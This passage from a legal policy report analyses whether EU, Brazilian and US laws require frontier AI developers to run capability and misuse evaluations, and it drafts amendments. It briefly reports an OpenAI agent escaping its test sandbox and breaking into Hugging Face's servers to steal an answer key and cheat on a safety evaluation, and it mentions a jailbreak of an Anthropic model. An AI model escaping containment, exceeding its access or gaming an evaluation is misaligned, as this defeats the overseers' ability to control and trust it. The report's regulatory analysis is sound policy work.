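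The duty can therefore apply to a developer, and before deployment. However, the list of high-risk systems consists of uses much like those in Annex III, and the harms concerned are harms to rights. Regulators could extend the list. The criteria for doing so in Gomes's draft include a high potential for systemic harm, with cybersecurity as an example, and a significant risk to human health. A determined regulator might use these criteria to classify "general assistance with software" as high-risk, but it would have to describe a dangerous capability as if it were an application.

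Article 13 of the draft is another possible basis for requiring evaluations. It bans certain systems, including autonomous weapons and systems designed to enable the production of child sexual abuse material, and requires developers to adopt measures to prevent people from using their systems for the banned purposes. This duty applies whether or not a system is high-risk. A developer could hardly show that its measures work without trying to defeat them, so the duty implies a misuse evaluation. But the banned purposes do not include biological weapons or hacking.

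Brazil's draft AI law generally makes it voluntary for a company to carry out a preliminary assessment, in which it classifies its own system's risk. The civil-society coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) objected that the assessment should be compulsory, pointing out that the bill exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. The bill also has separate rules for general-purpose and generative AI. A summary of the Senate's text, Câmara dos Deputados' *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, lists the preliminary assessment as compulsory for generative AI, along with documentation of any systemic risks. These rules would require a developer to record the risks it knows of, but it is less clear that they would require it to look for others.

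Article 31 of an earlier, stronger version of the bill would have required developers of generative systems, before making them commercially available, to identify, analyse and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, the integrity of information and freedom of expression. The clause put the duty on the right party, set the right deadline and applied regardless of a system's purpose, so only the list of harms needed changing. Brasil de Fato reported that Gomes removed it on 5 December 2024 at the opposition's request, as part of the deal that got the bill through committee. The opposition's leader, Marcos Rogério, had argued that the passages on the integrity of information threatened free speech, but the outlet reported no objection to testing models before release.

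### The case for a broad reading

The best argument that existing law already requires a capability evaluation starts from the words "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in Article 9 of the AI Act. If a developer sells a general-purpose assistant and its brochures recommend it for screening job applications, that use is part of the assistant's intended purpose, which under Article 3(12) includes uses described in the provider's promotional materials. The assistant is then arguably a high-risk system, and under recital 85 general-purpose systems may be high-risk "by themselves". Its provider is the company that trained the model, which avoids the usual problem of the provider being a customer without access to the weights.

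That company must evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse. Article 3(13) defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. The definition does not exclude criminal behaviour. A developer that publishes a system card describing attempts to get hacking help from its model can hardly call such attempts unforeseeable. It also cannot rely on terms of use that prohibit them, because the definition covers uses the provider did not intend. The reference to other systems might also cover a model that, without anyone's instruction, causes harm while working with other AI agents.

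Article 9 protects health and safety. It requires the provider to estimate how serious the misuse could be and to test the product before it goes on the market. If the misuse is help with a biological weapon, the provider cannot make that estimate without measuring how much help the model can give. EU courts also read legislation in light of its purpose, and Article 1 of the Act lists a high level of protection of health and safety among its aims.

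The argument is much harder to make elsewhere. Gomes's draft has a similar phrase about foreseeable misuse, but it appears in Article 8, on human oversight of high-risk systems, and not in the clause on impact assessments. The GDPR refers to risk but not to misuse, and Colorado's 2024 Act limited developers' duty to the uses they had intended and agreed to.

### Where the broad reading fails

Misuse is defined as a departure from a system's purpose. This works well for a recruitment tool, whose provider should anticipate that a manager might use the scores to decide whom to dismiss. Recital 65 is aimed at cases like this. It describes misuse as the result of "readily predictable human behaviour" in the context of a particular system's characteristics and use. But if an assistant's purpose is to help with anything lawful, using it for any crime is misuse, and Article 9 does not indicate which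 crimes to test for. A provider that tested for fraud but ignored pathogens could argue that its selection was reasonable.

The same recital weakens the remedy by stating that providers should not have to give a system specific additional training to address foreseeable misuse, although it encourages them to consider doing so. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one of developers' main safeguards.

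A more basic problem is that the provider defines the intended purpose. The developer in the example could delete the sentence about job applications from its brochures and state in its instructions that customers must not use the assistant for recruitment, credit scoring or any other use in Annex III. Article 9 would then no longer apply, though the model would be just as dangerous. The Commission could not easily fix this by adding weapons development to Annex III, because Article 7 lets it add uses only within the areas the annex already covers. A testing duty that depends on how a company markets its model is a poor way to control biological risk, and a court would probably hesitate to find that the legislature intended such a duty.

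The Act's history gives a court another reason to hesitate. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. Providers would be exempt if their instructions ruled out all such uses. The final Act instead has a separate chapter for models, which includes the duty in Article 55. If Article 9 already required dangerous-capability tests, much of that chapter would be unnecessary.

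Moreover, the company with the duty is usually a customer of the developer and cannot carry out the test. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model sees it through an interface, behind filters that the firm cannot switch off. If its staff ask detailed questions about pathogens, they are likely to measure how well the filters work, and they may lose their account. Article 25 obliges suppliers of components to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information and technical access it needs to comply. This might get the firm a summary of the developer's results, but probably not the weights. Having a thousand firms repeat the same dangerous test on the same model would also be wasteful and probably unsafe. The firm's assessment also comes too late, because the firm can start building only after the developer has released the model to it.

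A narrower reading withstands these objections. An AI tutor that also grades pupils is high-risk because of the grading, and some pupils will predictably ask it how to make explosives. Its provider should have to test how it responds before selling it to schools. This would be a useful misuse evaluation of one product for its likely users, but it would not have revealed Mythos Preview's capabilities in April 2026.

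### A worked amendment

If the clause cannot be interpreted to impose the duty, a legislature can amend it. The following text is a composite modeled on provisions in Article 27 of the AI Act and Colorado's repealed law.

> A deployer of a high-risk AI system shall assess the risks that the system's intended use poses to the rights of the people it affects. The deployer shall complete this assessment when it first uses the system and review the assessment every year.

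The amended version changes the duty-bearer, the object, the harms and the timing. It is an illustrative draft and does not come from any law or bill.

> (1) The developer of a covered general-purpose AI model shall assess the risk that the model's capabilities, whether or not the developer intends their use, will materially contribute to:
>
> (a) the development or use of a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon;
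>
> (b) a cyberattack that causes death, serious injury or major disruption of essential services; or
>
> (c) harm of similar gravity caused by the model acting outside human control.
>
> (2) The assessment shall include:
>
> (a) a capability evaluation, which measures what the model can do in each of these areas when skilled testers try to elicit its capabilities, using a version that does not refuse their requests; and
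>
> (b) a misuse evaluation, which measures how much help a person with harmful intent could obtain from each version that the developer plans to release, with the safeguards that will remain effective after release.
>
> (3) The developer shall complete the assessment before first making any version of the model available to a person outside the developer, and shall review it before releasing a version with greater capabilities or weaker safeguards.

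Each change depends on the others. If the legislature only replaced "deployer" with "developer", the developer of a hiring tool would have to study the tool's effects on job applicants, which is useful but is not a capability evaluation of a general-purpose model. If it changed only the harms to be assessed, a bank would have to assess whether its credit-scoring system could help to build a weapon, and would answer "no" as a formality.

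The words "whether or not the developer intends their use" remove the link to an intended purpose. They also make the phrase "foreseeable misuse" unnecessary, which avoids arguments about which misuse is foreseeable. The list of harms is deliberately short because a general reference to public safety, though broader, would let the developer choose the easiest danger to test for.

Paragraph (2) would let a developer in Anthropic's position run one capability evaluation for both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, but it would require a separate misuse evaluation for each. The phrase about safeguards that remain effective after release is aimed at developers that publish their weights. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals with some further training, so the developer should not get credit for those refusals.

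Under paragraph (3), giving access to a few selected partners counts as release, so the duty would have applied to Mythos Preview in April 2026. The law would define "covered" elsewhere, probably with a compute threshold.

The draft would still need changes to the surrounding statute's rules on testing and publication. Laws of this kind often exempt research and testing before a product reaches the market, as the AI Act and the Brazilian bill both do. A developer could cite this exemption to avoid pre-market evaluations, so the amendment should state that the exemption does not affect the duty to evaluate. Brazil's bill would also make the conclusions of impact assessments public, except for trade secrets, according to Zanatta and Rielli. A description of how testers got past a model's safeguards should not be published, but it may not qualify as a trade secret.

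The rules on modified systems could also cause problems. In Gomes's draft, a deployer or distributor that substantially modifies a system becomes its developer. Under the amended clause, a small company that adapts a large model for dentists could therefore have to evaluate it for biological weapons risks. The definition of "developer" would have to exclude companies whose modifications do not plausibly affect the listed risks.

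Finally, the draft amendment attaches no consequence to a bad result. A legislature could adapt a provision in Gomes's draft that requires a public body to stop using a system if it cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks identified in an impact assessment. A similar rule for developers would make a model's release depend on the assessment's result, but it would also make the amendment much more controversial.

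### Amending an existing law or passing a new one

An amendment can rely on an authority, penalties and procedures that already exist, and it can pass quickly. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it was law by the following July. Legislators who have already accepted that companies should assess AI before using it may find it easier to extend that principle than to debate creating a new regulator.

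But reopening a law also gives its opponents a chance to weaken it. That same Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties by more than a year. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* recounts that Colorado legislators had been trying to revise the 2024 Act ever since it was signed. They removed the assessments before anyone had carried one out. Goodwin links the repeal to concern about overregulation, including the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws. If the Colorado Act had included a frontier-model clause, legislators would very likely have removed it in the same vote, even though the complaints about the Act concerned hiring and lending.

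Existing penalties and authorities may not suit the new duty either. Colorado's new law carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and only the attorney general can enforce it, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. A lender that mistreats thousands of applicants could owe a large sum, but a developer that skips the evaluation of one model might commit only one violation, and $20,000 is less than it would spend on the test. In Brazil, the data protection authority would coordinate the system while sectoral regulators supervise their own industries, but a general-purpose model belongs to no sector. The authority is gaining experience in a supervised trial, but TozziniFreire lists only three participants, whose products deal with the security of AI agents, railway management and medical advice.

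A separate statute avoids these problems, but legislators have to draft it from scratch. They can define the model, the harms and the penalty for this one purpose, and the statute's success does not depend on the existing law. This is the better course for a US state whose AI law protects consumers from unfair decisions, because almost every definition in that law would otherwise have to change. The EU took an intermediate approach by placing a separate chapter on models inside a general AI law, so the two sets of rules share an authority but define risk differently.

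Brazil could easily do the same, since its bill already has rules for general-purpose AI and has not yet passed. The Chamber could restore the deleted Article 31, replace the references to information and expression with a list of catastrophic harms, and require the two evaluations by name. This would meet the objection that led to the deletion. Any change would send the bill back to the Senate, but the deputies are already rewriting the text, and Motta has said they will not proceed without the Senate's agreement.

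## State frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a statute on frontier models. All three follow one template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and long passages are identical. They require developers to write a safety framework, follow it and report on it. None expressly requires developers to test a model, so any duty to test must arise from those requirements.

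### How the template works

Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, companies that train models above a compute threshold and earn more than $500 million a year. California's SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including how it defines and assesses thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. It must also describe how the company applies safeguards based on those assessments, and how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally.

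The company must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the company's catastrophic risk assessments under its framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

The law penalises a developer for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework owes a civil penalty, which makes a formerly voluntary policy binding.

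A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

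New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still attributes an older threshold of 100 people to New York. The Act differs from California's wording mainly in requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten matters. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) keeps California's verb, "approaches", and adds an annual outside audit.

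### Whether the text creates a duty to evaluate

The best argument that California's SB 53 requires risk assessments rests on its definition of a safety framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". On this reading, a company that publishes a document with no protocol for assessing risk has not published a framework, and so has not complied. The company must also implement what it writes, so it has to carry out the assessments. The act adds that courts should construe it liberally to achieve its purposes.

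But an assessment need not be a test. A company could assess a model by comparing its size and training data with those of an earlier model, without asking it any questions about virology. The framework must also describe how the developer "approaches" each of the ten matters. One of them is the use of third parties to assess risk, and nobody reads that item as a duty to hire them. A developer could argue that the item on capability thresholds likewise requires only a description.

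The reporting clause is no stronger, because it covers only assessments conducted under the framework. If the framework calls for no assessment of a particular model, the developer has none to summarise. Consistent with this, the legislature describes its intent in the findings as creating "more transparency" and adds that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", which the act does not require.

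A large developer must have some procedure for assessing catastrophic risk and must follow it. The developer decides whether the procedure includes a capability evaluation, which models it covers and how hard the testers try. This requires more than disclosure, since a company can't comply by announcing that it assesses nothing, but considerably less than the express duty in Article 55 of the EU AI Act.

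### Thin and detailed frameworks

Two invented clauses show how much depends on the developer's drafting. The first is thin:

> Before releasing a frontier model, senior staff consider whether it could pose a catastrophic risk. If they conclude that it could, the company applies appropriate safeguards.

The second is detailed:

> Before releasing a frontier model, the company runs its published biology and cybersecurity tests on a version that does not refuse requests. If the model exceeds the threshold on any test, the company does not release it until outside testers have tried and failed to defeat its safeguards.

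A company that promises only that senior staff will consider catastrophic risk before release can comply by holding a meeting. It can skip biology tests, use no outside testers, and release the model the same day. Its transparency report can truthfully state that senior staff considered the matter and found no catastrophic risk. A company that promises biology tests, outside testers and a waiting period breaks the law if it omits any of them. The statute therefore exposes the more careful company to more liability, and a cautious lawyer might well advise it to promise less.

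Some provisions do give companies a reason to test. A company that tells the public its model poses no catastrophic risk, without having tested it, may be making a misleading statement. The law excuses such a statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, and an untested assurance about a very capable model might not be reasonable. The company can reduce this legal risk by saying as little as possible.

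The attorney general could also argue that a framework with one vague sentence on each matter is not a "compliant document". This argument would be easier to win in New York, because its law includes the words "in detail". New York's law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements. The office could probably require developers to name the tests they use in their frameworks, but its authority to order tests that a framework doesn't mention would be weaker.

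Even a detailed framework leaves gaps, because it need only address catastrophic risk as the statutes define it. The definitions exclude information that people can get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. They also cover a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack by a skilled criminal who directs the model as an assistant arguably falls outside the definitions, so a developer could leave that kind of help out of its assessments.

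A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. On one reading, it could drop a test, release the model without it and publish the change up to 30 days later. The attorney general could argue that the developer must comply with the framework it has published, and that leaving an outdated one on its website misleads the public. The statutes don't settle the point, but they would have if they had required publication before a change takes effect.

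### The stronger duties that legislators dropped

Two earlier texts would have required much more. One was California's SB 1047, which passed the legislature in 2024 and which Goodwin (2025) describes as a stricter version of SB 53. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon. The developer would also have had to record the specific tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards. The bill would also have prohibited release if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or enable such a harm.

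The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in 2025, had a similar structure. A developer's safety protocol had to describe in detail how it would test whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the developer had to keep records detailed enough for the tests to be replicated. The Act also barred the developer from deploying a model if doing so would create such a risk.

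Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He said this could give the public a false sense of security. His objections were mainly about which models the bill covered rather than the duty to test them. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only above a compute threshold.

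When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, she objected in an accompanying memorandum to its "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Lawmakers had reportedly agreed to make her changes after they returned in January, according to JD Supra. The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the whole article with text close to California's. The final version also lowered the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

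The complaint about specificity is partly justified for the release prohibition. A developer can't know in advance how much risk a court will find unreasonable, and may find out only after a disaster. The problem is worse for a company that publishes its model's weights, because SB 1047 also covered risks from versions that other people had modified. A cautious company might withhold a model whose benefits outweigh its dangers.

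Supporters of the prohibition can reply that the law requires doctors, drivers and manufacturers to take reasonable care without defining it in advance, and that industry practice gradually establishes what reasonable care involves. They can also point out that without a prohibition, a developer may release a model despite a bad result if its own framework allows it.

The complaint is much weaker against the duty to test, because an instruction to test for named harms and keep replicable records is about as specific as anything in SB 53. California and New York dropped both the testing duty and the release prohibition, although either state could have kept the testing duty alone.

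### Dates, penalties and enforcers

| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
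| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Only California's law is in force as of December 2026. In Illinois, the duty to publish a transparency report appears to start a year before the duty to have a framework. The gap matters little in practice because the companies covered by Illinois's law already have frameworks under California's.

A penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For an expensive model, that would be far more than $1 million. In all three laws, the penalty clauses for breaches of the framework and reporting duties cover only large developers. A smaller frontier developer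 must publish a basic report and may not lie about catastrophic risk, but those clauses set no fine for breaking either rule.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 faced its first public test within six weeks of taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards required by the company's own safety framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the framework's "high" cybersecurity category. Under the framework, models in that category needed special safeguards against deception, sabotage of safety research and hidden capabilities.

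OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if high cyber risk came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the model's safety report. Its tests had found no such autonomy, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous.

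The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published a specific commitment, which is presumably how the drafters wanted the mechanism to work. The dispute also shows two ways such a commitment can weaken. A developer will seldom have to apply a safeguard that depends on a capability no test can reliably detect. And if a company may use the report it publishes with a model to explain what its framework means, it can in effect amend the framework at release.

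SB 53 is stricter than OpenAI's defence might suggest, because its good-faith exception covers only false or misleading statements. A company that honestly misreads its own framework has still failed to comply with it, although a court could consider that honesty when setting the penalty.

The Midas Project made its allegation publicly and could not have sued for a penalty. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

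### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In a more serious case in July, an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. In a letter on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) said the agent broke in to steal an answer key and cheat on a safety evaluation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

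California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the state calls the company a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive. It is asking a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found, and that it has since published independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

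California could bring nuisance and deception claims long before SB 53. Those claims offer remedies that SB 53 lacks, because its enforcement clause provides for a penalty but not for an order to change a company's practices or stop a release. A report due at release also comes too late to address harm a model causes during testing, so the relevant parts of SB 53 are its framework provisions on internal use. If OpenAI's framework promised little about securing its test environments, the company may have had few commitments to breach.

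Private groups have also sued under an older statute, California's Unfair Competition Law. In November four advocacy organisations filed a case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The law prohibits unlawful business practices, and courts let plaintiffs base a claim on a breach of another statute. A plaintiff could therefore seek an order against a developer that ignores its framework, even though only the attorney general can collect SB 53's penalty. This argument is helped by the fact that SB 53 leaves existing remedies intact. The plaintiff would still have to show that it lost money or property because of the breach, which may be difficult if the company only skipped a test.

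### Is transparency enough?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that SB 53 is too weak to serve as a federal standard. The law's text supports this view, because each company chooses its own tests and thresholds and faces only a small penalty for ignoring them. A weak state law does less damage than a weak federal one because another state can demand more, as Illinois did by requiring audits. If Congress adopted SB 53's wording and overrode state law, no state could demand more than SB 53 does.

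One reason to start with transparency is that little was known about good testing when SB 53 was written. A report from a working group that Governor Newsom commissioned strongly emphasized transparency and reporting, and may have encouraged Senator Scott Wiener to build the bill around them, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The legislature found that the major developers already had safety frameworks but did not all report consistently. Mandatory reports let officials compare testing methods before choosing one to require.

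Supporters regarded SB 53 as a first step, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, while Newsom's signing statement presented it as a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois have followed that blueprint without going further than California on testing. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Bonta now wants to go further and has introduced a bill with a state senator to slow AI development and manage its risks better (CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026)).

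Transparency has been useful because without it, outsiders could not have checked GPT-5.3-Codex against OpenAI's promises. But uncertainty about testing is a reason to let developers choose their tests for a while, but not to let them skip testing. Every major developer already runs capability evaluations, so a requirement to run them would add little to their work, and it would also bind any future competitor that preferred not to test.

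### The smallest amendment that would require testing

The obvious amendment is a new subdivision stating that a large developer shall test its models before release. On its own, this would probably carry no penalty. SB 53 penalises a developer that fails to publish a compliant document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework, and an untested model fits none of these if the framework is silent. The better place for the duty is inside the framework. One sentence at the end of section 22757.12(a) would do it:

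> The frontier AI framework shall require the large frontier developer to test each new frontier model, and each substantially modified version of an existing frontier model, for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk before deploying it.

The existing penalty covers publishing a non-compliant framework and breaking one's own framework, so it would apply to a developer that left this requirement out or that included it but skipped the tests. The developer could no longer remove the requirement by amending its framework, and its transparency report would have to summarise the tests because they were conducted under the framework. The same sentence could be added to New York's section 1421(1) and Illinois's section 10(a) without any other change.

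The sentence doesn't specify a test or a standard of effort, so a developer could still satisfy it with an easy test. It also doesn't change who decides whether to release a model. It therefore requires much less than SB 1047 would have, and neither governor's stated objection to the earlier bills would be a strong argument against it.

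## What the United States government can require under existing powers

No federal statute requires a developer to evaluate a general-purpose model before releasing it. The executive branch has therefore had to use powers that Congress granted for other purposes, such as organising industry for defence, controlling exports, and buying goods and services. President Biden used the defence power to obtain test results, and President Trump used export controls to take two models off the market. Neither president clearly ordered a developer to run a test that it had not already chosen to run.

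### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President steer industrial production towards military needs. Section 705 lets the President obtain information from any person, require reports and records, and inspect premises and property, where this is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. The President can also use this power to study whether American industry can support national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

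Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, used the Act to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", roughly meaning general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definition, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous or flawed behaviour.

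The order's reporting requirement for those results had two stages. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued guidance on red-teaming, a company had to report any tests it "has conducted" on matters such as biological weapons and software vulnerabilities, so a company that had run no tests had nothing to report. Once the guidance existed, the company had to report how its model performed in "relevant" tests based on it. This may have required the company to run those tests, but the order was unclear.

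In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent rule. A US company planning a training run of more than 10^26 operations within six months would have had to notify BIS every quarter and answer its questions, including any about red-team results, within 30 days. BIS never finalised the rule. Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal on 20 January 2025, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* recounts, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists it as defunct. The revocation did not change section 705 of the Defense Production Act, so a later president could make the same demand, provided Congress has kept the Act in force. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

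The argument that such a demand could compel new tests starts from the power to "require reports". Manufacturers answering a survey of the defence industry often have to compile figures they did not have before, and a test result is also information that a company can produce on request. The government can hardly judge whether industry can supply reliable models for defence if nobody has measured how they behave.

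A developer can respond that filling in a survey is clerical work, whereas a serious capability evaluation takes specialists weeks and creates new knowledge. Section 705 also exists to support the rest of the Act, and a study of the defence industry's capacity doesn't obviously include whether a chatbot could help a member of the public with virology. And the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of major economic importance under an old statute. The safer reading is that section 705 lets the government demand existing results but probably not require new tests.

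If a model counts as "property", government testers could arguably use the inspection power in section 705 to examine it themselves, without making the company create anything. But a court might reject this argument, because Congress wrote the clause with factories and ledgers in mind. Even if a court accepted it, section 705 would not let the government delay a release because of bad results.

### The export directive of June 2026

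Export controls have much more force. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can require a licence before a company sends controlled goods, software or technology abroad, or releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States (a "deemed export"). A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison.

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item. The letter required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world, even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.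 The company could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration and said the technique had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It also said it had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before launch, working with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations. If so, a voluntary evaluation with the government gave the release no legal protection.

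Lutnick cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation, section 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds are open to challenge. Section 4817 ties its controls to technologies identified through an interagency process that includes public comment. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department, also describes the controls as unprecedented in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The department had advised companies in 2009,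 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and a customer who types questions to Fable receives neither. A pending bill would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some members of Congress think it lacks that power now. The regulation also concerns particular countries, but the letter applied equally to Canadians and Russians.

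The government's best answer is that the danger was real. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive capabilities gave the finding about foreign intelligence services some factual basis. That basis supports a licence requirement for China more easily than a worldwide one.

No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing that it exceeded the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Another obstacle for the suit was that Congress exempted decisions under that Act from the usual procedure for challenging agencies in court. Legion dropped the case once the models were available abroad again, according to its law firm Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

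### How the controls ended

The government lifted the controls in two steps. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions named in an annex, and to their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He did not mention Fable 5.

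On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In the letter, which Reuters saw, he listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company failed to keep these commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026)). Anthropic brought Fable back with filters that blocked more cybersecurity requests but also passed some ordinary coding work to an older model. It also promised the government pre-release access to evaluate future models and their safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

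These commitments are not licence conditions, because there is no licence. If Anthropic released its next model without giving officials early access, the government could not fine it for breaking the promise. But it could restore the controls, which would probably be worse than a fine for a company with customers around the world.

### Could a licence depend on an evaluation?

BIS routinely attaches conditions to export licences, so it could very likely require an evaluation before licensing a model that is validly subject to export controls. The condition would have to relate to the reason for the control. A test of how well a model finds software flaws, and how easily a hostile user could defeat its filters, bears directly on whether foreign intelligence services could exploit the model. It is harder to connect that risk to a test of whether the model might escape its developer's control.

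A published control might work better than individual letters. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could define the technical parameters that concern it under 0Y521, a holding category in its control list. If those parameters described capabilities, such as building working exploits without human help, developers would have to measure them, because exporters are responsible for classifying their own products and can't know whether a model exceeds the threshold without testing it. The rule would thus require capability evaluations indirectly, and it would apply equally to every developer.

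But this power covers only exports, so a company could still use an untested model internally with American staff or, in principle, sell it only to Americans. In practice, Anthropic's shutdown showed that a licence requirement for foreigners can lead a company to withdraw a mass-market product altogether. Open models are a more serious gap because export regulations generally do not cover freely available software, so a developer that publishes its weights might avoid the control entirely.

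### Purchasing and use by federal agencies
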